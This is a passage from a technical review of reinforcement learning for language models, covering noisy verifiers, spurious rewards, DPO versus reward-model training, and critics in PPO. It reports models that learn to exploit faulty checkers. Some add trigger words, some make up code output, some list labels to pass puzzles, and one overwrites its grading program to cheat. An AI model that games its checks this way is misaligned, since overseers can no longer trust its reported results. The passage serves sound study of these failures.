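| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers that use a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
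| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random false positives harmed Qwen more than random false negatives did, as in Rad and colleagues' experiment, but the reverse was true for OLMo. The large losses came from false positives that the policy could learn to trigger. When the checker rejected a particular format, both models learned to avoid it, and when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

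The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the models added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly. Soon nearly every answer earned a reward whether or not it was correct, so the models had little left to learn from. With "python", the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output. The faulty checker rewarded this, and the models unlearned how to do the arithmetic.

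Egashira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, using a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. They predict the outcome from how often the phrase appears at the start of training and from its *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of the answers containing it when the exact checker scores them. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model trained with it ended up repeating the prompt and solved 2% of the sums. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers. The model trained with that phrase stopped using it before it could exploit it, and solved 89% of the sums.

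A checker's overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the correct value. The stricter checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Occasionally using an exact checker helped only in the milder cases. Using it at every tenth update largely prevented the losses from "Certainly", but preventing the collapse from "python" required using it at every second update.

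These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but the result held in OLMo3-32B, a larger model. The result gives some support to DeepSeek's preference for rules, since answer-matching rules mostly make false negatives. False negatives can still do harm, though. In a study of naturally occurring errors that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a maths checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

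### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models on rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when rewarded for format alone or for wrong answers.

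Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthened a skill the model already had, reasoning in the style of computer code. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but the clipping in GRPO may favour common tokens. Suppose clipping stops an increase once a token's probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 1% then stops at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't rise by 20% and so never reaches the limit. Random updates could therefore reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's output is. But the survey also cites work that finds the clipping effect too small to carry a learning signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

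Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with random, inverted and deliberately wrong ones, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test the model had not seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* suggests that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

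Memorised answers and existing skills both depend on what the model learned earlier, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides direct evidence that earlier training matters. It trained two versions of OLMo-2, from different stages of training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, so luck in which answers earned a reward can't be the whole explanation. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes.

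A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was good. Comparing correct rewards with random ones is more informative, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B the correct rewards added only 7.7 points over random ones. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the row with J = 0 is a similar control. Its gain of 0.6 points suggests that most of the 8-point gain with the exact checker came from the reward. Testing on problems written after the model's training data was collected, and on more than one family of models, helps to rule out memorised answers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so much of the evidence on tolerance to noise may be too optimistic for other models.

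### Tasks without a checker and checkers that fail

The most obvious objection is that many tasks have no checker. For example, no program can decide whether a poem is moving or advice is tactful. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which reliable rewards are hard to build, and calls scaling up pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

R1-Zero's score of 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges chat answers, shows the limits of rule-based rewards. R1's training added supervised examples and, in the last stage, learned reward models. R1 scored 62.1 before that stage and 87.6 after it. The stage also included more rule-based training, and the judge may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward models, but maths and coding checks alone seem unlikely to have produced such a rise.

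Even when a checker exists, it may test something narrower than the task. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a case involving logic puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and has to find the rule behind them, such as "every red object belongs to group A". The checker tested only whether the model's output gave each example the right label. Trained models learned to pass by listing the labels one by one ("object 1 is in A, object 2 is not"), and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The checker applied its test correctly, but from about update 250 the reward it gave diverged from the true reward. A stricter checker that used equivalent versions of the puzzles kept the gap near zero.

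A policy can also tamper with the checker if it has access to it. In another experiment in the survey, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Proof checkers are harder to exploit, but they confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement they were given. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof can earn a reward for solving a different problem.

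### Rubrics and trained verifiers

By 2026, developers were extending the approach to medicine, science and open-ended writing. One method uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include telling the user to call an ambulance and asking about shortness of breath. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and an answer that meets three out of four might earn a reward of 0.75.

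Another method is to train a verifier, a model that decides whether an answer or a proof is correct. For DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for mathematical proofs, DeepSeek trained a proof verifier before it trained the prover. Earlier, when choosing supervised examples for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had similarly used DeepSeek-V3 to compare some answers with the known solution when it had no rule for doing so.

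Both methods bring back the learned predictor that verifiable rewards were supposed to replace. A trained verifier, like a reward model, predicts a judgement of an answer. Its task is easier than a general preference model's if it is given a reference solution or a specific criterion. But it can still misjudge unfamiliar answers, and the policy can still learn to produce the answers it misjudges.

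Plesner and colleagues compared rewards from real tests with rewards from a language model (the verifier) that predicted whether code would pass them, using the same programming task. The policy scored 48.7% before training and reached a best score of 90.0% with real tests. It came close with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, reaching 87.1%, but reached only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each verifier had a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

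Other learned judges have approved answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi report that some language models approve an answer that consists only of a colon. In one training run, the judge was prone to approving phrases that typically introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". False positives of this kind led to collapse in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

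Rubrics add the risk that the criteria leave out something people care about, which a more accurate judge can't correct. In a study of medical questions, among the criteria that a weak judge newly counted as met, the share it got wrong rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. A stronger judge did not show this trend. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those from before training on 78.4% of the prompts.

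Some developers combine the two kinds of check. TinyV runs the rule first and consults a small trained verifier only when the rule rejects an answer. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. The verifier can accept correct answers that the rule rejected, but it can also accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

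## Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

DeepSeek trained a verifier for mathematical proofs before it trained the prover, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. A similar difference in difficulty may explain why two-stage training often beats DPO. In theory it shouldn't, because a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from, and the two methods return the same policy under ideal conditions. Swamy and colleagues argue that two-stage training does better because a reward is easier to learn than a policy.

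### The generation–verification gap

Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking a completed one takes a minute, because one only has to look for repeated digits. Computer scientists call this difference the *generation–verification gap*. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, but most researchers believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

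A reward model verifies outputs, while a policy generates them. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one, so if people judge summaries by a fairly simple standard, a reward model should need fewer comparisons than a policy. Liu and colleagues note a similar gap between verifying and generating for annotators, but the claim here is about what the network has to learn.

Ng and Russell's case for inverse reinforcement learning rests on the same idea, but they could assume that there were far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. Language-model developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained network, so there may be as many candidate rewards as policies. Swamy and colleagues reply that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from few examples, even when they could represent far more complicated ones. A reward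 model can therefore learn a simple reward early in training, but a policy network doesn't benefit from this tendency if every good policy is complicated.

Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the learned reward. This takes computing time but no further human judgements, and it limits the result to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If a million policies fit the comparisons equally well but only a hundred are optimal for a simple reward, the two-stage method returns one of those hundred, whereas DPO may return any of the million.

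Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons while considering only this smaller set of policies, provided the policy network can represent every policy in the set. They see no practical way to restrict DPO to this set without learning a reward first. The theorem doesn't show that the smaller set contains the better policies, which depends on whether people's preferences are simple.

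### A controlled test on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested whether two-stage training has a real advantage by keeping everything else as equal as they could. The task was to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They used the 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. After supervised training on example summaries, the same model was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and both learned from the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

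They also used DPO's formula for all policy training, so differences between DPO and PPO can't explain the results. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. Online DPO trained on the policy's own new summaries, ranked by the learned reward model, so it is a two-stage method here.

GPT-4o then compared the policies' summaries of 600 test posts with summaries written by people. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won, averaged over three training runs:

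| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the smaller model, one round of online DPO scored 6.4 points higher than one pass of offline DPO, although both take the same number of updates. A second pass over the human comparisons added 2.5 points to offline DPO, while a round of online DPO added 9.6, so the reward model could improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons. With 600 posts, chance can easily move a single win rate by about two points, so the larger differences are probably real.

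The score of 59.3 needs qualifying because the online round in that run measured distance from the DPO policy instead of the supervised model. The policy could therefore move further from the supervised model than in the other runs, including the one that scored 56.1.

### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues object to the idea that answers written by the current policy might be valuable in themselves. They argue that a reward model fitted to the old comparisons labelled these answers, so the labels added no information about what people want.

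The KL penalty might also explain why offline DPO does worse than online training, since offline DPO can't measure the penalty on the answers the policy now gives. But adding the missing penalty, as Song and colleagues did in HyPO, only partly closes the gap. SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, also does well on several benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues add that all their runs used the same form of penalty. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the penalty in the online runs applied to summaries that the policy itself had written, which is where Song and colleagues say it is needed.

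Online training might also make optimisation easier by adding redundant examples, just as extra digits make a sudoku quicker to solve even when the original digits already determine the solution. If so, more redundant examples should help further. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts used for online DPO, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

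The gain from online DPO does not seem to depend on reward models making better use of varied data. The human comparisons included summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Offline DPO scored 56.8% with this dataset, and a further round of online DPO raised the score to 65.2%, nearly as large a gain as before.

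However, online DPO that started from the supervised model scored only 58.8%, so its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2. This was expected, because offline DPO was now also learning from the supervised model's own summaries. The result still suggests that part of the original lead came from training on text like the policy's own.

The remaining possibility is that reward models score new answers more accurately, and the evidence supported this. On unseen human comparisons, the smaller reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.567 for a version of DPO without a reference policy. The order was the same when each model picked the best of 25 summaries. The comparison was not perfectly even, because the reward model was trained with a learning rate ten times higher.

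Swamy and colleagues accept that reward models judge better, but think this needs explaining. Both kinds of model start from the same network and learn from the same data, yet they differ even on familiar kinds of answers. Their explanation is again that the reward is simpler than the policy.

### Two tasks where the advantage nearly disappeared

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, it should also need a smaller network. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy nearly as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. For the smallest policy, a larger reward model brought no clear benefit.

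If their explanation is right, two-stage training should also lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is no simpler than producing one. They built two such tasks. In one, the model summarised each post in two words. An answer this short needs almost no planning, so a policy can do well by scoring the possible answers and favouring the best. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the labels and the reference summaries. The supervised model won 6.3% of comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. A further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, whereas the same step had added 9.6 points on full summaries.

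The other task used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary that the model can't see. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would have to memorise all the human summaries, and a policy that had memorised them could repeat them. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO brought the score to 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO brought it to 0.358.

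Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers them better, and offline DPO loses less by not sampling new answers. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model could hardly learn the reward, and a poor reward model is unlikely to help. Shi and colleagues also suggest that the policy network in this task may be too weak for new answers to make much difference.

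### Why a policy also has to learn values

A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy must choose the first token before the rest of the answer exists. The best choice depends on how the answer is likely to continue, which a value function predicts. Swamy et al. and Shi et al. both give this as the reason a policy is harder to learn.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the first token. But the reference policy gets the second token right 90% of the time after first token A, and only 10% of the time after first token B. Under the KL-penalised objective, the value of a first token a is

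q(a) = β log E[exp(r(a, b) / β)]

where the average is over the second tokens b that the reference policy would write. With β = 0.5, A is worth 0.95 and B is worth 0.25. The best policy therefore makes A about four times as probable, relative to B, as it was under the reference policy.

A reward model has to learn only the rule about the second token. A policy also needs a value for every possible first token, of which there may be 32,000, and these values depend on the reference policy's token probabilities as well as on the reward. In a longer answer, the policy needs such values at every token except the last.

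The reward determines the best policy, and the best policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. But as Swamy and colleagues point out, a policy's values can be computed by taking a logarithm, while finding the best policy for a reward requires reinforcement learning. The two-stage method runs that reinforcement learning, whereas DPO has to learn the resulting policy from the comparisons.

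### How many comparisons each method needs

Shi and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about two-token answers. They describe each first token by d numbers, or features, of which only k affect the reward. Statisticians call a reward *sparse* when k is much smaller than d. After n comparisons, the average squared error in the predicted reward differences is, up to constant factors:

reward model: at most √(k log d / n)

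DPO's implicit reward: at least d / n

The reward model can learn to ignore the irrelevant features, so the total number of features enters its expression only through a logarithm. DPO can't do this, because the value of a first token depends on how the reference policy continues, which can involve every feature. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 5,000 comparisons, the expressions come to about 0.14 for the reward model and 2 for DPO.

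In this example, the theorem shows a difference between the methods only up to about 1.1 million comparisons. DPO's expression falls faster as n grows, and beyond that point it is smaller than the reward model's. The proof assumes that both methods are given the second token's effect on the reward. It also relies on a fitting method that penalises the reward model for using many features, which isn't part of the standard recipe. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) objects that this fitting method was tailored to the reward it had to recover.

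A small experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests the same. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model with 774 million parameters, both as a reward model and with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The labels showed which answer was better in one version and which was safer in the other. The reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared the two methods in a simpler setting. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and the policy's log-probabilities are, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d_P features. Leaving aside constants and a term for the KL penalty, the regret is about

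two-stage method: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn)

With the best β for DPO, which is about √(d_P / n), DPO's regret is also about √(d_P / n). The two methods' regrets then differ only because of the number of features. If the policy has 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO's regret is ten times as large, and DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons to do equally well.

If β stays fixed, DPO's regret falls faster than the two-stage method's as data increases, so DPO can do better when comparisons are plentiful. Nika and colleagues note that language-model training usually has fewer comparisons than features, which favours the two-stage method. DPO has the advantage when the reward model can't represent the true reward but the policy network can represent the best policy. The two-stage method then has an error that more data cannot remove, while DPO's corresponding error shrinks if the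 developer lowers β as the number of comparisons grows.

### When one of the networks is too weak

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-2 Large to test their predictions about networks too limited to represent what they should learn. They compared the two-stage method with online DPO, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to give safe answers. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward.

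| Which network can express the truth | Better method in theory | Set-up with GPT-2 Large | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | True reward; whole policy trained | Two-stage ahead when rewards were scaled up |
| Reward model only | Two-stage, and online DPO may not catch up | True reward; first half of the policy frozen | Two-stage ahead |
| Policy only | DPO | Reward model with only its last layers trained; whole policy trained | Online DPO ahead |
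| Neither | Depends on the case | Weak reward model; first half of the policy frozen | Online DPO ahead |

The experiments used set-ups designed to match the theory, with three runs of each on a small model. The results show that these effects can occur in a language model, but they don't show which row of the table describes ordinary training.

The theory also assumes that the labels on new answers reflect people's true preferences, which gives online DPO an advantage it often lacks in practice. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, a learned reward model supplied these labels. When online DPO does better in theory, this may be partly because it receives more human judgements.

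### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than a separate reward model in tests with models of two to seven billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues attribute such differences to the generation–verification gap, since a model that provides an implicit reward must generate responses as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues reject this explanation.

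Their objection is that an implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without making correct answers, in total, more than exp(δ/β) times as probable as they were under the reference policy. With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is 7.4. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy that ranks answers perfectly may still produce one only about seven times in a billion.

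Razin and colleagues confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia models with one billion parameters on pairs of one correct and one incorrect route. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the models with the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

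This counts against the generation–verification gap as the reason separate reward models judge better. The gap could still make DPO's policies worse, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that can recognise a correct route but can't produce one is of little use as a policy.

Their explanation is instead that an implicit reward depends on particular words. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of specific tokens, so training that makes "I agree" more probable may not raise the probability of "That is my view too", and may even lower it.

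To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original statements perfectly. When they paraphrased the statements, the separate reward models were still right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The differences were smaller on realistic data. These are the percentages of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly, averaged over six models with between one and eight billion parameters:

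| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In the third row, the direct method is ahead by ten points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. An implicit reward does worse on familiar content in unfamiliar words, but not on all unfamiliar data. Such rewording is probably common during training, as the policy finds new ways to answer similar prompts.

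Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the implicit reward that best predicts people's choices on the pairs in the data, out of those its network can express, with frequent pairs counting for more. Which pairs are frequent doesn't matter if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise it affects DPO's errors, even with unlimited comparisons.

In the example with three answers, DPO made the best answer, B, less probable because nearly all the comparisons were between A and C. If nearly all had been between A and B, the same policy would have raised the probability of B from 33% to 42% and the average reward from 2 to 2.09. With an accurate reward model, the two-stage method would end up close to this better policy in both cases.

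Results from AuxDPO, Gopalan and colleagues' modified version of DPO, suggest that direct methods can overcome some of this weakness. After training on chat comparisons with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. The researchers compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so the result doesn't show whether it can match two-stage training.

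### DPO against PPO in larger tests

DPO performed comparably to PPO in its first tests. Shi and colleagues say this may be partly because PPO had a weak reward model in one of those tests, and they cite two larger comparisons from 2024 in which PPO performed better.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues tested Llama models on safety and programming. PPO consistently beat DPO once they normalised PPO's advantages, used large batches and updated its reference policy gradually. They also found that DPO could favour answers unlike those in its training data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO with a good reward model could beat DPO on Tülu 2, a family of open models.

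Evidence from 2025 is more mixed. In the experiments with DVPO, which uses a frozen value model, PPO beat DPO on two of the three chat benchmarks and lost on the third. Which method does better can therefore depend on the benchmark, even for the same pair of models.

Comparisons of DPO with PPO change the algorithm, the source of the training answers and the use of a reward model at once. They can help a developer choose a method, but they can't show whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy. Swamy and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that question because it used one training formula throughout.

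### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would make answers harder to produce without changing their length or how well the data cover them. Neither the two-word task nor the ROUGE-L task did this. A suitable experiment could compare two tasks on networks of numbered points. In one, the correct answer is a Hamiltonian cycle, on networks small enough for the starting model to find one occasionally. In the other, the correct answer is the list of points in numerical order. Both answers are lists of the same length that a program can check, but only the cycle is hard to find.

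For each task, the starting model would write the answers, and a program would label as many pairs as the experimenters needed, perhaps from 1,000 to a million. The experimenters would train one policy with offline DPO and another with a reward model and online DPO. A third policy would also write new answers during training, but would rank them with its own implicit reward. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, using a DPO policy's own implicit reward to pick the best of its summaries raised the win rate, though a separate reward model worked better.

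If Swamy and colleagues are right, the two-stage method should need far fewer comparisons than offline DPO to reach the same success rate on cycles, but not on ordered lists. An equal lead on both tasks would count against their explanation. If the lead comes from new answers, the policy that ranks its own answers should do about as well as the one with a reward model. To test Razin and colleagues' explanation, the experimenters could rename the points after training. If reliance on particular tokens is the main cause, DPO should then fall further behind on both tasks.

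Swamy and colleagues also predict that two-stage training will have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns or work by AI agents. A first test could use networks with more points, as long as the starting model could still solve some of them.

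## When a value model improves the policy

PPO trains a critic to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, while GRPO does not use one. Several 2026 studies tested whether a better critic leads to a better policy, and the answer depends on how the update uses the critic and how much data each update has.

### Noise and bias

With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, and its errors add noise to the policy's updates. With a lower λ, those errors can also bias the updates.

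Suppose a half-written proof can continue with step X, after which the policy succeeds 60% of the time, or step Y, after which it succeeds 40%. The policy chooses each step equally often, so the value before the choice is 0.5. With λ = 1, the advantage of X is the final reward minus 0.5. This is +0.5 or −0.5 in any one proof and averages +0.1, but it takes about 100 proofs containing X to distinguish that average from zero.

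With λ = 0, the advantage is the critic's prediction after X minus its prediction before. This is +0.1 every time if the critic is accurate, but −0.2 if it wrongly predicts 0.3 after X. If the same critic is right about Y, the advantage of Y is −0.1, so the policy learns to prefer Y, the worse step, however many proofs it writes.

A wrong baseline does no such harm on average. The update for a token is its advantage times ∇ log π(a | s), the direction that makes the token more probable. If the baseline b(s) is the same for every possible next token, its average contribution is

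b(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the average advantages of X and Y would be −0.3 and −0.5. X would still be 0.2 ahead, but the individual updates would be noisier.

### How batch size decides between PPO and GRPO

Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so a biased method with little noise should do best when batches are small. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models.

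They judge each method by the direction of its gradient, the change to the policy's weights that should raise the reward fastest, because common optimisers largely ignore the gradient's length. *Alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, so a value of 1 means that they point the same way. The *noise scale*, ν, is the variance of the gradient from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With B answers in a batch, the expected cosine is about

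c / √(1 + ν/B)

In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 400, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 100 answers, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 2,400 answers. With 10,000 answers, the expected cosine is 0.78 for PPO, which cannot exceed 0.8 at any batch size, and 0.91 for GRPO.

On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, this formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. PPO's average gradient was always less well aligned than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Wei and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on language models, where they rely on the training results.

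They also varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic, using VAPO's formula for adapting λ to answer length. At the first token of a long answer, the final reward kept almost none of its weight in one version, 14% in another and 51% in a third. VAPO's own setting relies on the critic even more than the first version. The table shows average test scores in per cent. The maths model was Qwen2.5-3B. In the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B ran commands on a computer for up to 64 turns.

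| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, almost no weight | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

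PPO did better than GRPO with small batches. With the largest batches, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that gave the final reward some weight and outperformed the one that gave it almost none. The terminal results come from one training run per method and batch size, so those gaps are less certain.

A critic helps more in longer tasks, because a single reward at the end gives less information about each action when there are many. In Pendulum, where a program swings up a pole and balances it, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at 4 episodes per update when episodes lasted 5 steps. It needed 256 episodes per update when they lasted 25 steps, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps, the two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch tested.

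Critics also saved computing time when the budget was small. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update took an estimated 91 GPU-hours and did about as well as GRPO with 512 answers, which took 342. The estimate for PPO excludes pretraining the critic, which took about 50 more GPU-hours. At 2,048 answers, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

These results do not show that a more accurate critic is always better. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the least reliant version on a 0-to-1 scale. Much of the benefit in these tasks must therefore have come from the baseline.

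In maths, Wei and colleagues compared an ordinary critic with one that was also given the reference answer and a solution, which the policy did not have. By the last token, the informed critic explained 97% of the variation in reward and the ordinary critic explained 53%, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, when the policy still had most of its choices to make, so the extra accuracy probably came too late to help much.

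GRPO's updates may also contain some of the information a critic would supply. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) argues that gradients from later tokens flow back through the network to earlier ones and approximate a value signal.

### Value flattening

A critic can be good at predicting which answers will succeed and still miss the step where an answer goes wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this *value flattening*. They stopped each of 64 answers at 19 points and had the policy finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. During training, PPO's critic got better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less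 within each answer.

They give two causes. One is that with λ = 1 the critic learns to predict the same final reward R at every token. For predictions v₁ to v_T with average v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within an answer. In the earlier example of a failed proof, the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and the reward was 0. The loss is 0.217, of which 0.029 comes from the variation, and the critic could avoid that 0.029 by predicting 0.43 throughout. With unlimited data this would not matter, because over many answers the loss is lowest when every prediction equals the true value, but the critic usually has only one outcome for each partial answer.

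The other cause is that neighbouring tokens share almost all the text before them, so they produce nearly the same update to the critic. Thousands of these similar updates make its predictions more alike. The problem also appeared in FrozenLake, a simple maze game, and got worse in larger mazes.

Their remedy, SP³O (sparse PPO), trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, plus a fourth near the end of very long ones. The critic still makes a prediction at every token. Its error in tracking changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The policies improved too, as these average scores for two sizes of Qwen3 show:

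| Method | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Other reasoning, 4B | Other reasoning, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.6 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 47.9 | 56.4 | 64.9 |
| SP³O | 45.6 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 66.4 |

The critic was only a baseline in these runs, so flat predictions mainly made the updates noisier. The eight-point gain on the smaller model is surprisingly large for a reduction in noise, though ordinary PPO did poorly there and had fallen behind GRPO. The larger model gained two points.

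The evidence for the explanation is also weaker than the evidence for the result. When Li and colleagues chose the three points at random, the smaller model scored 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO. Yet this version should have reduced both causes of flattening, because three random points in a long answer are usually far apart. Covering the end of the answer also seems to matter. Without the fourth point, the score fell from 45.6 to 44.1, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

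### Critics that reason before predicting

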